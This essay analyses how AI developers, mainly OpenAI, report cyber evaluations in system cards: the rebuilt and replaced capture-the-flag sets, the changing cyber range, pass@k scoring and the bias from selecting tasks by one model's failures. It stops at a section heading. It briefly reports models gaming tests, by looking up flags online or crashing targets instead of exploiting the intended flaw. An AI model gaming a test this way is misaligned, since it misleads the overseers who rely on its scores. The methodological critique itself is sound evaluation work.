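# Dropped, renamed and replaced cyber evaluations in AI developers' system cards

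## How system cards report cyber tests, and how a series of scores breaks

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how the model performed on safety and capability tests. Some developers call it a model card or a framework report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, is more than 200 pages long and has a chapter on cyber evaluations, which test whether a model can find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page collects the company's cards and addenda that update earlier cards.

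Readers outside the companies use the cyber chapters to judge how capable one model is and how fast models are improving. Judging the rate of improvement requires comparing scores from several cards, and that comparison becomes unreliable when a developer changes the test between cards.

### From a score to a verdict

Developers test for cyber skills because a model that is good at breaking into computers could help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "cyber offense" among the systemic risks the company tracks, mainly the risk that a model might lower the barriers to large, sophisticated attacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a more practical reason, which is that understanding what a model can do lets a company design suitable safeguards before release. Law is another factor.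 Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how test scores lead to a decision, using two levels of dangerous cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is "Critical" if, with no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad goal alone. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model, and commits to halting further development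 of a Critical one until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI staff first run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" that the company set in advance. They compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The committee can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper work such as expert testing. It considers the scores but is not bound by them, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

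A developer can also assign a model a capability level because it cannot rule that capability out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) treats the model as High on this basis, because it passed "canary thresholds" on three tests. OpenAI regards strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the Critical level.

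A verdict of this kind compares one model with one threshold, so it doesn't need last year's score. A safety team can therefore replace a test that is no longer useful with a better one and still have what it needs for its decision, but an outsider can no longer follow the trend. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each risk category and its reasons for deploying a model, though it may redact or summarise this information. It does not promise to keep the tests comparable.

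### Three kinds of test

A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a security puzzle in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak program or system to retrieve a short hidden text, the flag. OpenAI uses public challenges in web applications, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacks on running programs, cryptography and a miscellaneous category. Grading is easy because the flag is either right or wrong. But the puzzle's author has planned the route to the flag in advance, and the challenge tests isolated technical skills, so it gives little evidence of whether a model could plan and run a whole campaign against a messy real organisation.

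A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must chain several attack steps to reach a goal. For example, it might have to enter one machine, find credentials there and use them to move to another. This comes closer to a real operation but is still easier, and OpenAI gives two reasons in describing its own range: nobody defends the network, and it lacks the clutter of a real workplace, so the best route stands out. Ranges also tend to have few scenarios. With 15, one extra pass raises the overall pass rate by almost seven percentage points.

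The remaining kind of test uses flaws in real software. OpenAI runs CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of known vulnerabilities in web applications, and Anthropic reports tests named ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. How much help the model gets matters a great deal. In CVE-Bench's "one-day" setting, the model receives a description of the flaw, while in the "zero-day" setting it receives only a general account of its task. The one-day setting therefore mostly measures exploitation, and the zero-day setting also requires the model to find the flaw. Using real software makes a test more realistic but doesn't make it broad, because skill with web applications is limited evidence of skill with operating systems.

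### What goes into a score

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a benchmark score as the output of a measuring instrument. In simplified form:

score = h(ability; protocol, budget, judge) + error

The function h differs between tests and between versions of the same test. The protocol covers how the tester prompts and equips the model, the budget is how much computation the model may use, and the judge is whatever decides whether an answer is right. A change in any of these can change the score even if the model's ability stays the same.

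Much of the test protocol is determined by the harness, the software that gives the model tools, turns and time. For CTFs, OpenAI supplies a Linux machine with common security tools and a way to run commands on it. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, allowed GPT-5.4 up to 1,000 turns per challenge. Changes to a harness can have large effects on scores. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a non-security benchmark, rose from 42% to 95% after staff fixed faults in the tasks and grading and switched to a less restrictive harness.

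The version of the model tested can also vary. Developers save many versions during training, called checkpoints or, by Anthropic, snapshots. Anthropic tests final snapshots unless it states otherwise, whereas Irregular tested what OpenAI describes as a "near-final, representative checkpoint". Some developers also test a variant without safety training, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it.

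Then there is the number of attempts. Models behave differently from run to run, so testers usually let them try each task several times. A common summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give a way to estimate it. The tester makes n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c attempts that succeed:

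pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt failed. The tester computes the result for each task and averages over tasks.

Suppose a model tries a challenge 16 times and succeeds once. Its pass@1 is 1/16, or about 6%, and its estimated pass@12 is 1 − C(15, 12)/C(16, 12) = 1 − 455/1,820 = 75%. Chen and colleagues show that using the pass@1 rate to calculate the chance of at least one success in 12 tries gives a biased estimate, which here is 1 − (15/16)¹², or 54%.

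The figures 16 and 12 come from OpenAI, which makes 16 attempts at each CTF and records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", a rollout being one attempt. Taken literally, this means scoring only the best 12 attempts, which would give the invented challenge 100%. So one success in 16 can appear in a card as anything from 6% to 100%, depending on the scoring rule. The number of attempts also has a large effect on real results. On a programming test, the model that Chen and colleagues studied solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

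### Five kinds of break

A series break is a point where successive scores under one heading stop measuring the same thing. A break can happen in five ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the developer does | Example | What a reader can still compare |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the test | The spring card has a cyber range result and the autumn card has none | Nothing after spring |
| Changes part of the task set (the challenges that make up the test) | Ten of 40 challenges give way to new ones | The 30 shared challenges, if both cards give results task by task |
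| Changes the whole task set under the same name | "Advanced CTFs" now means 40 different challenges | Nothing, although the heading suggests otherwise |
| Changes the scoring or the attempt budget | The card moves from pass@1 to pass@12 | Everything, if the new card also gives the number of successes for each task |
| Replaces the test with a new one | A test on browser flaws takes the place of the CTFs | Nothing directly, but the new name warns the reader |

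Even a partial change to a task set can break a series of scores. Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 challenges, a score of 75%. If the developer removes ten easy challenges that the model had solved, the same model scores 5 out of 10, a drop of 25 percentage points with no change in ability. A team that rebuilds its task set may well improve the harness at the same time, and then nobody outside can tell how much each change affected the score.

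Developers differ in how they tell readers about a break. The most useful practice is to announce the change and give the reason. OpenAI does this in a part of the GPT-5.4 card unrelated to cyber. It plans to omit from future cards two tests of how well overseers can monitor a model's reasoning, until it has fixed their grading. A developer may instead give no reason and write only that it now uses an updated set. Readers then know not to compare new scores with old ones, but not whether the new set is harder or why the developer changed it.

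A silent change is one that the developer doesn't mention in the card, so readers can find it only by comparing two cards. The clue may be a different number of challenges, a reworded description, or a score for an older model that differs from the one in that model's own card. Silence isn't proof of concealment, since the developer may have thought the change too small to mention. A mismatched score is an unreliable clue because the older model may have changed while the test stayed the same. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures at launch.

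### Bridging results

A bridging result is a score for the same model on both the old and the new version of a test. Suppose Model A scores 80% on the old version in January, and Model B scores 60% on the new version in June. A reader can't tell from those two numbers which model is better, because B may be weaker or the new version may be much harder.

Suppose the developer also runs A on the new version, with the same harness and the same number of attempts, and A scores 35%. B is ahead by 25 points on the new version, and the apparent decline came from a harder test. If A had scored 75% instead, B would be the weaker model. Without A's score on the new version, readers can't tell whether B is better or worse than A.

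A single bridge isn't enough to convert all the older scores. If a still older Model Z scored 50% on the old version, a reader can't tell from A's two scores whether Z would get 5% or 20% on the new one. Converting Z's score takes many shared models. Costa fits a line between old and new scores, on a suitable scale, where a slope of 1 means that the new version shifts every model by the same amount. For one pair of test versions with seven shared models, the slope was about 1.2, so the new version also stretched the gaps between models. Costa estimates that an analyst would need roughly 23 to 31 shared models to detect a 10% departure from a simple shift, assuming similar noise and spread. No developer is likely to rerun that many for a system card, but one or two bridges would still allow a comparison between neighbouring models, which is the one most readers want.

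In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a checklist for evaluators to state which choices of data, prompts, scoring and access make a comparison across versions fair.

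### Ordinary reasons for changing a test

Most tests eventually saturate, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates strong models. Anthropic points out that the problem starts before scores reach the maximum, because when only the hardest tasks remain unsolved, a large gain in ability produces a small gain in score. Continuing to report a saturated test preserves the series but gives readers very little information.

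Solutions to public CTFs also circulate online, where a model may see them in training or look them up during the test. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, call this "solution contamination". In the agency's logs for Cybench, a public set of CTFs, they found that models succeeded in at least 0.3% of runs by searching the web for flags and walkthroughs. That share is small, but each case raises the score, and more resourceful models may find more solutions.

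Some tests are broken because servers fail, software ages or graders accept solutions they should reject. Hamin and Edelman found that in at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, models succeeded by crashing the target instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Broken tasks can also make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the task is more often at fault than the model. A developer that repairs or removes such tasks improves the test but also breaks the series of scores.

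The threat that worries the developer may also change. CTFs with scripted solutions were a reasonable test when developers wanted to know whether a model had basic attack skills. They can't show whether a model can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, which is what OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns, so a company whose models are approaching that threshold has good reason to switch to tests on real software.

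None of these reasons prevents a bridge, but they affect which model to run on which test. Running the new model on the old test adds little if that test is saturated, and gives misleading results if its answers have leaked. Running the older model on the new test avoids both problems, though it takes some computing and staff time. It works less well only when the new test is so hard that the older model scores zero, because the results then show that the newer model is better, but not by how much.

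## OpenAI's capture-the-flag set: fewer levels, then new challenges under the same heading

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 capture-the-flag tasks in 2024 and kept publishing results for later models under the same heading. In its o1 card, the company attributed a slight difference from the o1-preview results to an updated methodology. It made larger changes between April 2025 and July 2026, when it rebuilt the set once and then replaced it, stopped reporting two of its three difficulty levels, and stopped stating how many attempts a model gets.

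The published description hardly changed in that time. In both 2025 and 2026, OpenAI listed the same five categories of public challenge and the same kind of Linux machine. The details that differ are below, where "chart only" means that OpenAI plotted a score without giving it in the text.

| Model and date of card | Challenges | Levels reported | Attempts and metric | Older models named for comparison | Score, professional level |
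|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Over 100 | High school, collegiate, professional | 16 attempts, pass@12 | Earlier o-series models | 59% and 41% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Over 100, rebuilt set | The same three | 16 attempts, pass@12 | o3 and o4-mini, both rerun | Chart only |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Over 100 | The same three | 16 attempts, pass@12 | o3, ChatGPT agent | 27%, from a later article that names no level |
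| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Not stated | Professional | 16 attempts, pass@12 | Chart only | 76% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025, and GPT-5.4, 2026 | Not stated | Professional | 16 attempts, pass@12 | Chart only | Chart only |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Not stated | Professional | 16 attempts, pass@12 | Chart only | "Saturated" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 63, new set | Professional | Not stated | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 96.7% |
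| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 63 | Professional | Not stated | Chart only | 97.06% |

### The rebuilt set of July 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3, with 12 attempts at each challenge, solved 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the collegiate ones and 59% of the professional ones. The smaller o4-mini solved 80%, 55% and 41%. An in-house expert had assigned each challenge's level by judging the skills it required.

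Three months later OpenAI published a card for ChatGPT agent and said it had rebuilt the set. It had added more recent challenges, balanced the types of challenge across the levels, and removed tasks that were trivial or tested nothing meaningful. Models scored "roughly 30–50% lower" on the new set, and OpenAI warned against comparing these scores directly with those in earlier cards. It focused on runs without web browsing so that models couldn't look up solutions. OpenAI documented this break in the series well, because it explained what had changed and why, gave the approximate effect on scores, and reran o3 and o4-mini on the new set to connect the old results with the new.

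The rough figure of "30–50% lower" could mean percentage points, which would take o3's professional score from 59% to between 9% and 29%. It could also mean a share of the old score, which would give 30% to 41%. The second reading fits better with what OpenAI published next.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, lists o3 as the best model on professional challenges and ChatGPT agent as the best on collegiate ones, with GPT-5 no better than earlier releases. Its description of the challenges doesn't mention the July rebuild, so anyone who skipped the July card, where OpenAI had properly announced the change, wouldn't know about it. A reader comparing the August card with o3's own would expect o3's professional score to be about 59%, but it should be far lower because the tasks are different. The only warning is OpenAI's usual note that scores from newer versions of older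 models "may vary slightly" from those at launch, which doesn't cover a fall of 18 points or more caused by a change of tasks.

The wording also changed slightly between July and August. In July OpenAI required a non-trivial chain of steps for all collegiate and professional challenges "and most of the High School CTFs", but it dropped the high-school clause in August. It also described the testing machine first as "Kali Linux", a version of Linux made for security work, and then as a "Linux box". These edits may be stylistic, or they may reflect small changes to the easy tasks and the harness. The published text gives no way to tell.

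### Only the professional level remains

OpenAI appears to have dropped the two easier levels in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025). It wrote that it had "historically" reported all three levels but "will focus on professional CTFs", because capabilities had risen and it was investing in more rigorous tests. The future tense suggests that OpenAI made the decision for this card. By December the same sentence was in the present tense.

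OpenAI's reason for dropping the easier levels was fair. o3 had already solved 89% of the high-school challenges on the old set, and even after the rebuild the easy levels could not have stayed informative for long. Readers also lost little, because OpenAI had previously reported the levels separately and the professional scores could still be followed.

Until August, OpenAI had described "over 100" challenges across three levels. In November it also dropped that number and didn't give one for the professional level alone. Without that count, readers can't judge how much of a difference between two models might be chance. If a third of the old set was professional, say 33 challenges, each one is worth three percentage points, and a score of 76% has a standard error of about seven points from the choice of challenges alone. With 60 challenges, the error would be between five and six points.

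OpenAI keeps a running list of changes to its cyber tests. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the list's November entry covers only the cyber range and leaves out the dropped CTF levels. In both the November and December cards, the summary table still described the CTF test as covering high-school, collegiate and professional challenges, under the heading "Professional". OpenAI had corrected that line by the time of GPT-5.4.

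### The rise from 27% to 76%

The best-known numbers from this series come from an article rather than a system card. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* gives CTF results of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. Trade publications repeated both figures, including Infosecurity Magazine in *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI's sentence reporting them doesn't specify a level or metric, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

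The 27% and 76% scores seem mostly comparable. The 76% is a professional-level score, since OpenAI reported no other level in November. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a review of that card, gives the same figure. The 27% is very probably professional-level too. It is slightly below the 30% to 41% that o3 would score on the rebuilt professional set under the second reading above, and OpenAI placed GPT-5 behind o3 at that level. It would also be oddly low for either of the easier levels. OpenAI described 16 attempts and pass@12 in both August and November. The latest change to the CTF set in November's list of past changes is the July 2025 rebuild, so the tasks are probably the same too.

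My confidence in this reading is therefore fairly high, but several things make the jump look larger than the underlying progress.

The 49-point gain is measured from GPT-5's score on the professional challenges, but o3 scored higher in the same August 2025 system card. The gain over OpenAI's best model at the time is therefore smaller.

The set-up also changed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained for compaction, which lets a model carry its work over from one context window (the stretch of text it can take into account at once) to the next. OpenAI let it use up to 10 windows in these tests and named its ability to keep working on long tasks as one of the main causes of the improvement. Some of the 49 points therefore come from letting the model work for longer. A risk assessment should include compaction, because attackers would get it along with the model. But measuring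 how much more skilled the model became would require a run limited to one window, and the card doesn't describe one.

Something other than compaction probably caused 23 points of the 49-point gain. According to the *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* review, the November chart also shows GPT-5-Codex, an intermediate model, at 50%. That model came before the training for compaction.

Pass@12 also exaggerates some kinds of progress. Suppose a model always fails half of the challenges, then begins to solve each of those once in 16 attempts. Its success rate per attempt rises by about three percentage points, while its pass@12 rises by more than 37. A large jump in pass@12 can therefore mean that the model now occasionally solves challenges it always failed before, which is real progress but doesn't show reliable skill.

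Irregular, an outside evaluator, ran both models on its own challenges and found no gain. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26 of 41, while GPT-5 had solved 29. The reviewer called it bizarre that this went without comment. OpenAI did offer a partial explanation, saying that Irregular had too little time to make full use of compaction. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher quoted in the review, asked why OpenAI couldn't have waited a few more days. Both results can be right, since the challenges and set-ups differed, but together they make it hard to treat the rise from 27% to 76% on OpenAI's set as a measure of how fast cyber skill in general grew that autumn.

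The figures are also hard to compare with those in the older card. The published professional scores fall from 59% for o3 in April to 27% for GPT-5 in August, then rise to 76% in November. The July rebuild of the challenge set accounts for almost all of the fall.

### Sixty-three new challenges

In November 2025 OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended making the cyber tests harder. OpenAI kept using the CTF set for several more models, until it wrote in the GPT-5.5 card that GPT-5.5 had saturated it and that there was no point in running GPT-5.5 Pro on it.

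OpenAI replaced the set in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July. The card covers three models, Sol (the most capable), Terra (cheaper) and Luna (the fastest). OpenAI called the new set "a different, more challenging set" than in earlier cards. Staff had picked 63 challenges from diverse categories on which GPT-5.3-Codex had low solve rates even with a lot of computing power. That model was five months old when the new card came out, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is dated 5 February.

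Sol scored 96.7% on the new set, which OpenAI called saturation. The set was already too easy for the best model in the first card that included it, but it still separated the weaker models. Terra came second, followed by GPT-5.5, Luna and GPT-5.4.

To rule out the Critical level, OpenAI had Sol look for flaws in well-defended real software, and Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity. OpenAI applied the same conclusion to Terra and Luna because they did worse than Sol on tests such as the CTFs. This use of the set only requires it to rank models within one family, which it does well enough, so the scores don't need to be comparable with those in older cards.

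OpenAI announced the break clearly but was vague about the set's history. It explained that most challenges in the "initial set", which it had curated "years ago", were saturated, but it had rebuilt that set only a year earlier. The description is loosely true if many old challenges survived the rebuild, as they may have. Even so, a reader who knows only the 2026 card would conclude that OpenAI had used one set from the beginning until July 2026, and might treat scores from before and after the rebuild as a single series.

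### What 96.7% means

The new card also lacks the sentence about 16 attempts and pass@12. OpenAI says in the introduction that it now plots scores against reasoning effort (how much thinking a model does on a problem) instead of reporting a single number. So 96.7% is probably the highest point on a curve, but OpenAI doesn't say which metric it used.

The figure can't simply be the share of the 63 challenges solved, because 60 solved would give 95.2% and 61 would give 96.8%. It could be an average over repeated attempts or a pass@k estimate, or some challenges may be missing from the run.

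If 96.7% is an average over attempts, Sol hardly ever fails. If it is a pass@12 estimated from 16 attempts, it could come from a model that solves each challenge only two or three times in 16, a success rate of about 15% per attempt. Either result would be impressive on challenges chosen for difficulty, but the difference would matter a great deal to an attacker who has to avoid detection.

The threshold is also hard to compare across the two sets. OpenAI reported that all three GPT-5.6 models exceeded its High threshold on this test. In November 2025, a score of 76% on the old professional set had fallen short, so the threshold then was above 76%. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card's text whether it kept the same number for the harder set. If it did, the threshold became stricter in July 2026. If it set a new one, outsiders can't tell whether that threshold is harder or easier to meet. This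 makes little difference for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had treated its flagship models as High since GPT-5.3-Codex, but it would matter for a smaller model near the threshold.

### How far back the bridging results reach

OpenAI lists scores on the 63 new challenges for only two older models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It had also run both on the previous professional test, so their results link the two sets, but only as far back as GPT-5.4, a model from earlier the same year. OpenAI lists no score on the new challenges for GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5 or o3.

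GPT-5.5's scores are a poor way to link the old and new sets. The model had saturated the old set, so its score there shows only that its ability was near or above the top of that scale. GPT-5.4's scores are more useful if that model still had room to improve on the old set.

Shared models nominally link the results from April 2025 to July 2026. The reruns of o3 and o4-mini connect the first set with the rebuilt one, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 connect the rebuilt set with the set of 63. But Costa estimated that a proper conversion would need more than twenty models. Two shared models per link are enough to rank neighbouring models, but not to infer a rate of progress from the rise between o3's 59% and Sol's 96.7%.

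The change of challenge set is harder to notice in the next card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers revised versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. Sol's score is 97.06%. OpenAI kept the sentence on how it chose the 63 challenges but cut the two before it, in which it had explained that the set was new and harder and that the old one was saturated. A careful reader can still infer the change from the number 63 and the mention of GPT-5.3-Codex, but someone quickly comparing this card with GPT-5.5's will see two saturated CTF scores and may assume they come from the same test.

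The 0.36-point difference between the July and August figures is not meaningful. It is smaller than the 1.6 points that one of the 63 challenges is worth, and the August figure comes from a near-final checkpoint of a different version of Sol.

### Choosing challenges by one model's failures

Picking tasks that a recent model fails is a sensible way to make a test harder. This selection also biases comparisons with that model, whether or not anyone intends it to.

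Luck partly explains why the filtered set looks hard. Suppose a model solves each of 200 challenges half the time. The testers run it on each challenge four times and keep those it solved at most once. Each challenge has a 5 in 16 chance of being kept, so about 62 remain, with a recorded success rate of 20%. These 62 are no harder than the 138 that the testers threw out. The model was just unlucky on them, and would solve about 50% if it tried them again.

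Suppose a new model, no better than the old one, scores 50% on the 62 challenges. The increase from the old model's 20% would not reflect any gain in ability, even though it would look like a large advance.

More attempts would reduce this effect. If the testers tried each challenge 16 times and kept those solved at most four times, the same 25% cutoff, only about 8 of the 200 would be kept because of bad luck. OpenAI's phrase "with high compute" may mean that it ran many attempts, in which case luck could play only a small part in the 63. OpenAI published neither the number of attempts nor the cutoff, so the size of the effect is unknown. Rerunning GPT-5.3-Codex on the finished set and reporting only the new runs would remove the effect.

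A rerun would not remove the other part of the bias, which comes from weaknesses peculiar to one model. For example, two equally capable models with unrelated strengths might each reliably solve half of the 200 challenges. If a developer kept only the 100 that the first model fails, that model would score zero on them however often it tried, while the second would score about 50%. The developer could avoid this by choosing challenges that several different models find hard.

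The least reliable comparisons are those between GPT-5.3-Codex and later models on these 63 challenges, especially those that use the original filtering runs. The rise from "low solve-rates" in February to 96.7% in July is one of these, and it overstates the progress by an unknown amount. The set may also put GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage, since OpenAI described its cyber results as closely matching those of GPT-5.3-Codex. If the two models share weaknesses, the set is unusually hard for both, which would widen the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sol. That possibility weakens the only link between the old and new sets that was likely to be useful.

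Selecting challenges that a model failed tends to collect broken ones, since no model can solve a task whose server doesn't work. Sol's score shows that few of the 63 can be impossible. Leaked solutions are harder to rule out, because the challenges are public and a later model may have seen write-ups in training that GPT-5.3-Codex had not. Models might also find solutions by browsing. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it was focusing on runs without browsing, but its July 2026 description doesn't mention browsing.

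The ranking of Sol, Terra and Luna is much more reliable. OpenAI didn't select the challenges based on any of these three models' failures, so the filter gives none of them an obvious advantage.

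## OpenAI's cyber range: expanded, left out, then brought back with fewer scenarios

OpenAI's cyber range has changed about as often as its CTF set, but readers can correct for more of the changes. OpenAI's 2026 tables list every scenario by name, with a pass or fail for each model, so anyone can recompute two models' scores using only the scenarios they share. The overall percentages that go with those tables are less reliable, since those of three older models fell in August 2026 although none of their results had changed.

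| Model and date of card | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 2 | 30 and 16 | pass@12 for each scenario |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 2 | 30 and 16 | pass@12 for each scenario |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 5 | 30 | pass@12 for each scenario |
| GPT-5.4, 2026 | 15 | 16 | Share of scenarios solved at least once |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 15 | 16 | Share of scenarios solved at least once |
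| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | None | None | None |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | 13 | 16 | Share of scenarios solved at least once |

### Two scenarios that no model solved

OpenAI introduced the range in April 2025 with two scenarios. "Online Retailer" imitated the network of a small web shop. "Simple Privilege Escalation" was much smaller and required a model to gain higher access rights on a second machine. OpenAI described it as closer to a CTF than to a network exercise. Staff tested each model with three levels of help: only the goal and a login key, a rough plan as well, or partial code for the solution. They also tested the older models GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini for comparison.

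No model solved either scenario without the code, so OpenAI also counted the milestones each model reached, such as finding a particular password. It warned that this measure was rough because some milestones were hard to detect automatically. The counts differed slightly between models. In the easier scenario, o4-mini reached every milestone unaided but then failed at the final step.

In July OpenAI repeated the test for ChatGPT agent with the same scenarios and numbers of attempts. The agent solved neither scenario without the code. On the easier one it got slightly further than o3 but not as far as o4-mini. OpenAI reported the two scenarios separately "because their difficulty and realism differ substantially". This is also a good argument against the single percentage it adopted later.

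### The expansion of August 2025

With GPT-5, OpenAI kept both scenarios, added three and marked the additions as new. It rated all five as light or medium difficulty. It raised the number of attempts on light scenarios from 16 to 30, and it stopped testing models with solution code because that had become too easy. It disclosed each of these changes and reran o3 and ChatGPT agent on all five scenarios.

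Other developers could follow this example. The reruns provide bridging results for two models. The old scenarios also kept their names, so readers can follow them separately from the new ones. Readers couldn't do this with the CTF set that OpenAI had rebuilt a month earlier, because OpenAI reported results for those challenges only as a group.

For runs with hints, OpenAI switched from pass@12 to pass@1 but didn't list the switch among the differences from earlier cards. This change sharply lowers the score of a model that succeeds only rarely. OpenAI also stopped publishing the milestones when most unaided scores were still zero and partial progress was the main thing left to compare.

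GPT-5 solved none of the five scenarios unaided. Its smaller version, GPT-5 mini, solved Simple Privilege Escalation twice in 30 attempts and, with hints, became the first model to solve Online Retailer. OpenAI thought the smaller model did better because the larger one typically stopped working sooner.

### One success in 30 attempts

ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at Simple Privilege Escalation in July and succeeded in one of 30 in the August rerun. OpenAI attributed the improvement to the larger number of attempts, and a short calculation supports that explanation.

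Suppose the agent's true success rate was 1 in 30 in both months. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is then

1 − (29/30)¹⁶ ≈ 42%

so the agent would fail all 16 attempts about 58% of the time. The July result is what one would expect more often than not from a model with exactly the ability it showed in August.

A second calculation doesn't require assuming a success rate. The agent succeeded once in 46 attempts, 30 of which were in August. If nothing changed between the two months, the success was equally likely to fall on any of the 46 attempts, so the chance that it fell in August was 65%.

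The same result looks much more dramatic as a pass@12 score. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, no successes in 16 attempts gives 0% and one success in 30 gives 40%. A reader who saw only those percentages would conclude that the agent had improved a great deal, but OpenAI prevented this by publishing the counts.

Running more attempts makes the pass@12 estimate less erratic but doesn't raise it on average, because the formula accounts for the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 30 has a true pass@12 of about 33%. With 16 attempts, its estimated score must be either 0% or at least 75%, since a single success gives 12/16. With 30 attempts, a single success gives 40%, which is close to the true 33%.

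### Fifteen scenarios and a looser rule

By GPT-5.4, OpenAI's cyber range had 15 scenarios, including all five from August 2025. OpenAI no longer reported results with hints, and it had replaced pass@12 with a simpler rule that counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. The combined pass rate is the percentage of scenarios passed.

Under this rule, the number of attempts affects the score. A model that succeeds once in 30 attempts on average would pass a scenario 42% of the time with 16 attempts and 64% of the time with 30. OpenAI has used 16 attempts throughout 2026, so this affects comparisons with August 2025 but not comparisons within 2026.

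The rule also gives unstable results for scenarios that a model rarely solves. A model that succeeds in about 4% of attempts has an even chance of passing, so two identical models with that success rate would get different results half the time. A model with a 17% success rate, by contrast, passes about 95% of the time.

Some of the published results look like this kind of instability. GPT-5.2-Codex passed the Leaked Token scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it. GPT-5.3-Codex passed Firewall Evasion, GPT-5.4 failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it. Firewall Evasion alone accounts for the drop from GPT-5.3-Codex's 80% to GPT-5.4's 73.3%, which OpenAI described as "a step down". GPT-5.4 may have been less capable, but a single scenario is weak evidence under this rule. OpenAI's tables give only "PASS" or "FAIL". The number of successes in 16 attempts would be much more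 informative, because a fall from twelve to none is stronger evidence of a decline than a fall from one to none.

Another weakness of the combined rate is that it counts every scenario equally. In EDR Evasion, the network's automated defences temporarily lock out a model that sets off too many of them at once. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.5 was the company's first model to pass this scenario. That may be the most informative result in the table for judging risk, but it adds no more to the combined rate than a pass on Simple Privilege Escalation.

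### Absent in July 2026

OpenAI listed six cyber tests of its own in the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, but the range wasn't one of them. In the same part of the card, it explained why it had a new CTF set and why it had revised its tests of AI self-improvement, one of which was becoming saturated while another contained problems that models couldn't solve under test conditions. It gave no reason there for leaving out the range. The card's only range results came from the UK AI Security Institute, which has its own ranges.

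The cyber range was one of the three tests behind GPT-5.4's High rating. OpenAI had matched each test to a skill that severe cyberattacks had required in the past, and the skill for the range was automating an attack from beginning to end. In July, OpenAI listed only the CTFs and CVE-Bench as tests for the High level. It still rated all three GPT-5.6 models High, so leaving out the range can't have made their ratings more lenient.

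An earlier omission may have mattered more. In March 2026 OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that it rated below High, but included no range result. The smaller model scored about seven points below the full GPT-5.4 on the CTFs and three points below it on CVE-Bench. The full model had met all three thresholds, so the smaller one presumably missed at least one, but readers can't tell which. It might have missed the CTF threshold, or it might have missed the one for the range.

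OpenAI may have left the range out of the July card because the tests weren't ready in time. Saturation is another possible reason, since GPT-5.5 had passed 14 of the 15 scenarios, but not a very convincing one. OpenAI published CTF results in the same card even though Sol had saturated that set too, and it brought the range back four weeks later.

### Back in August with 13 scenarios

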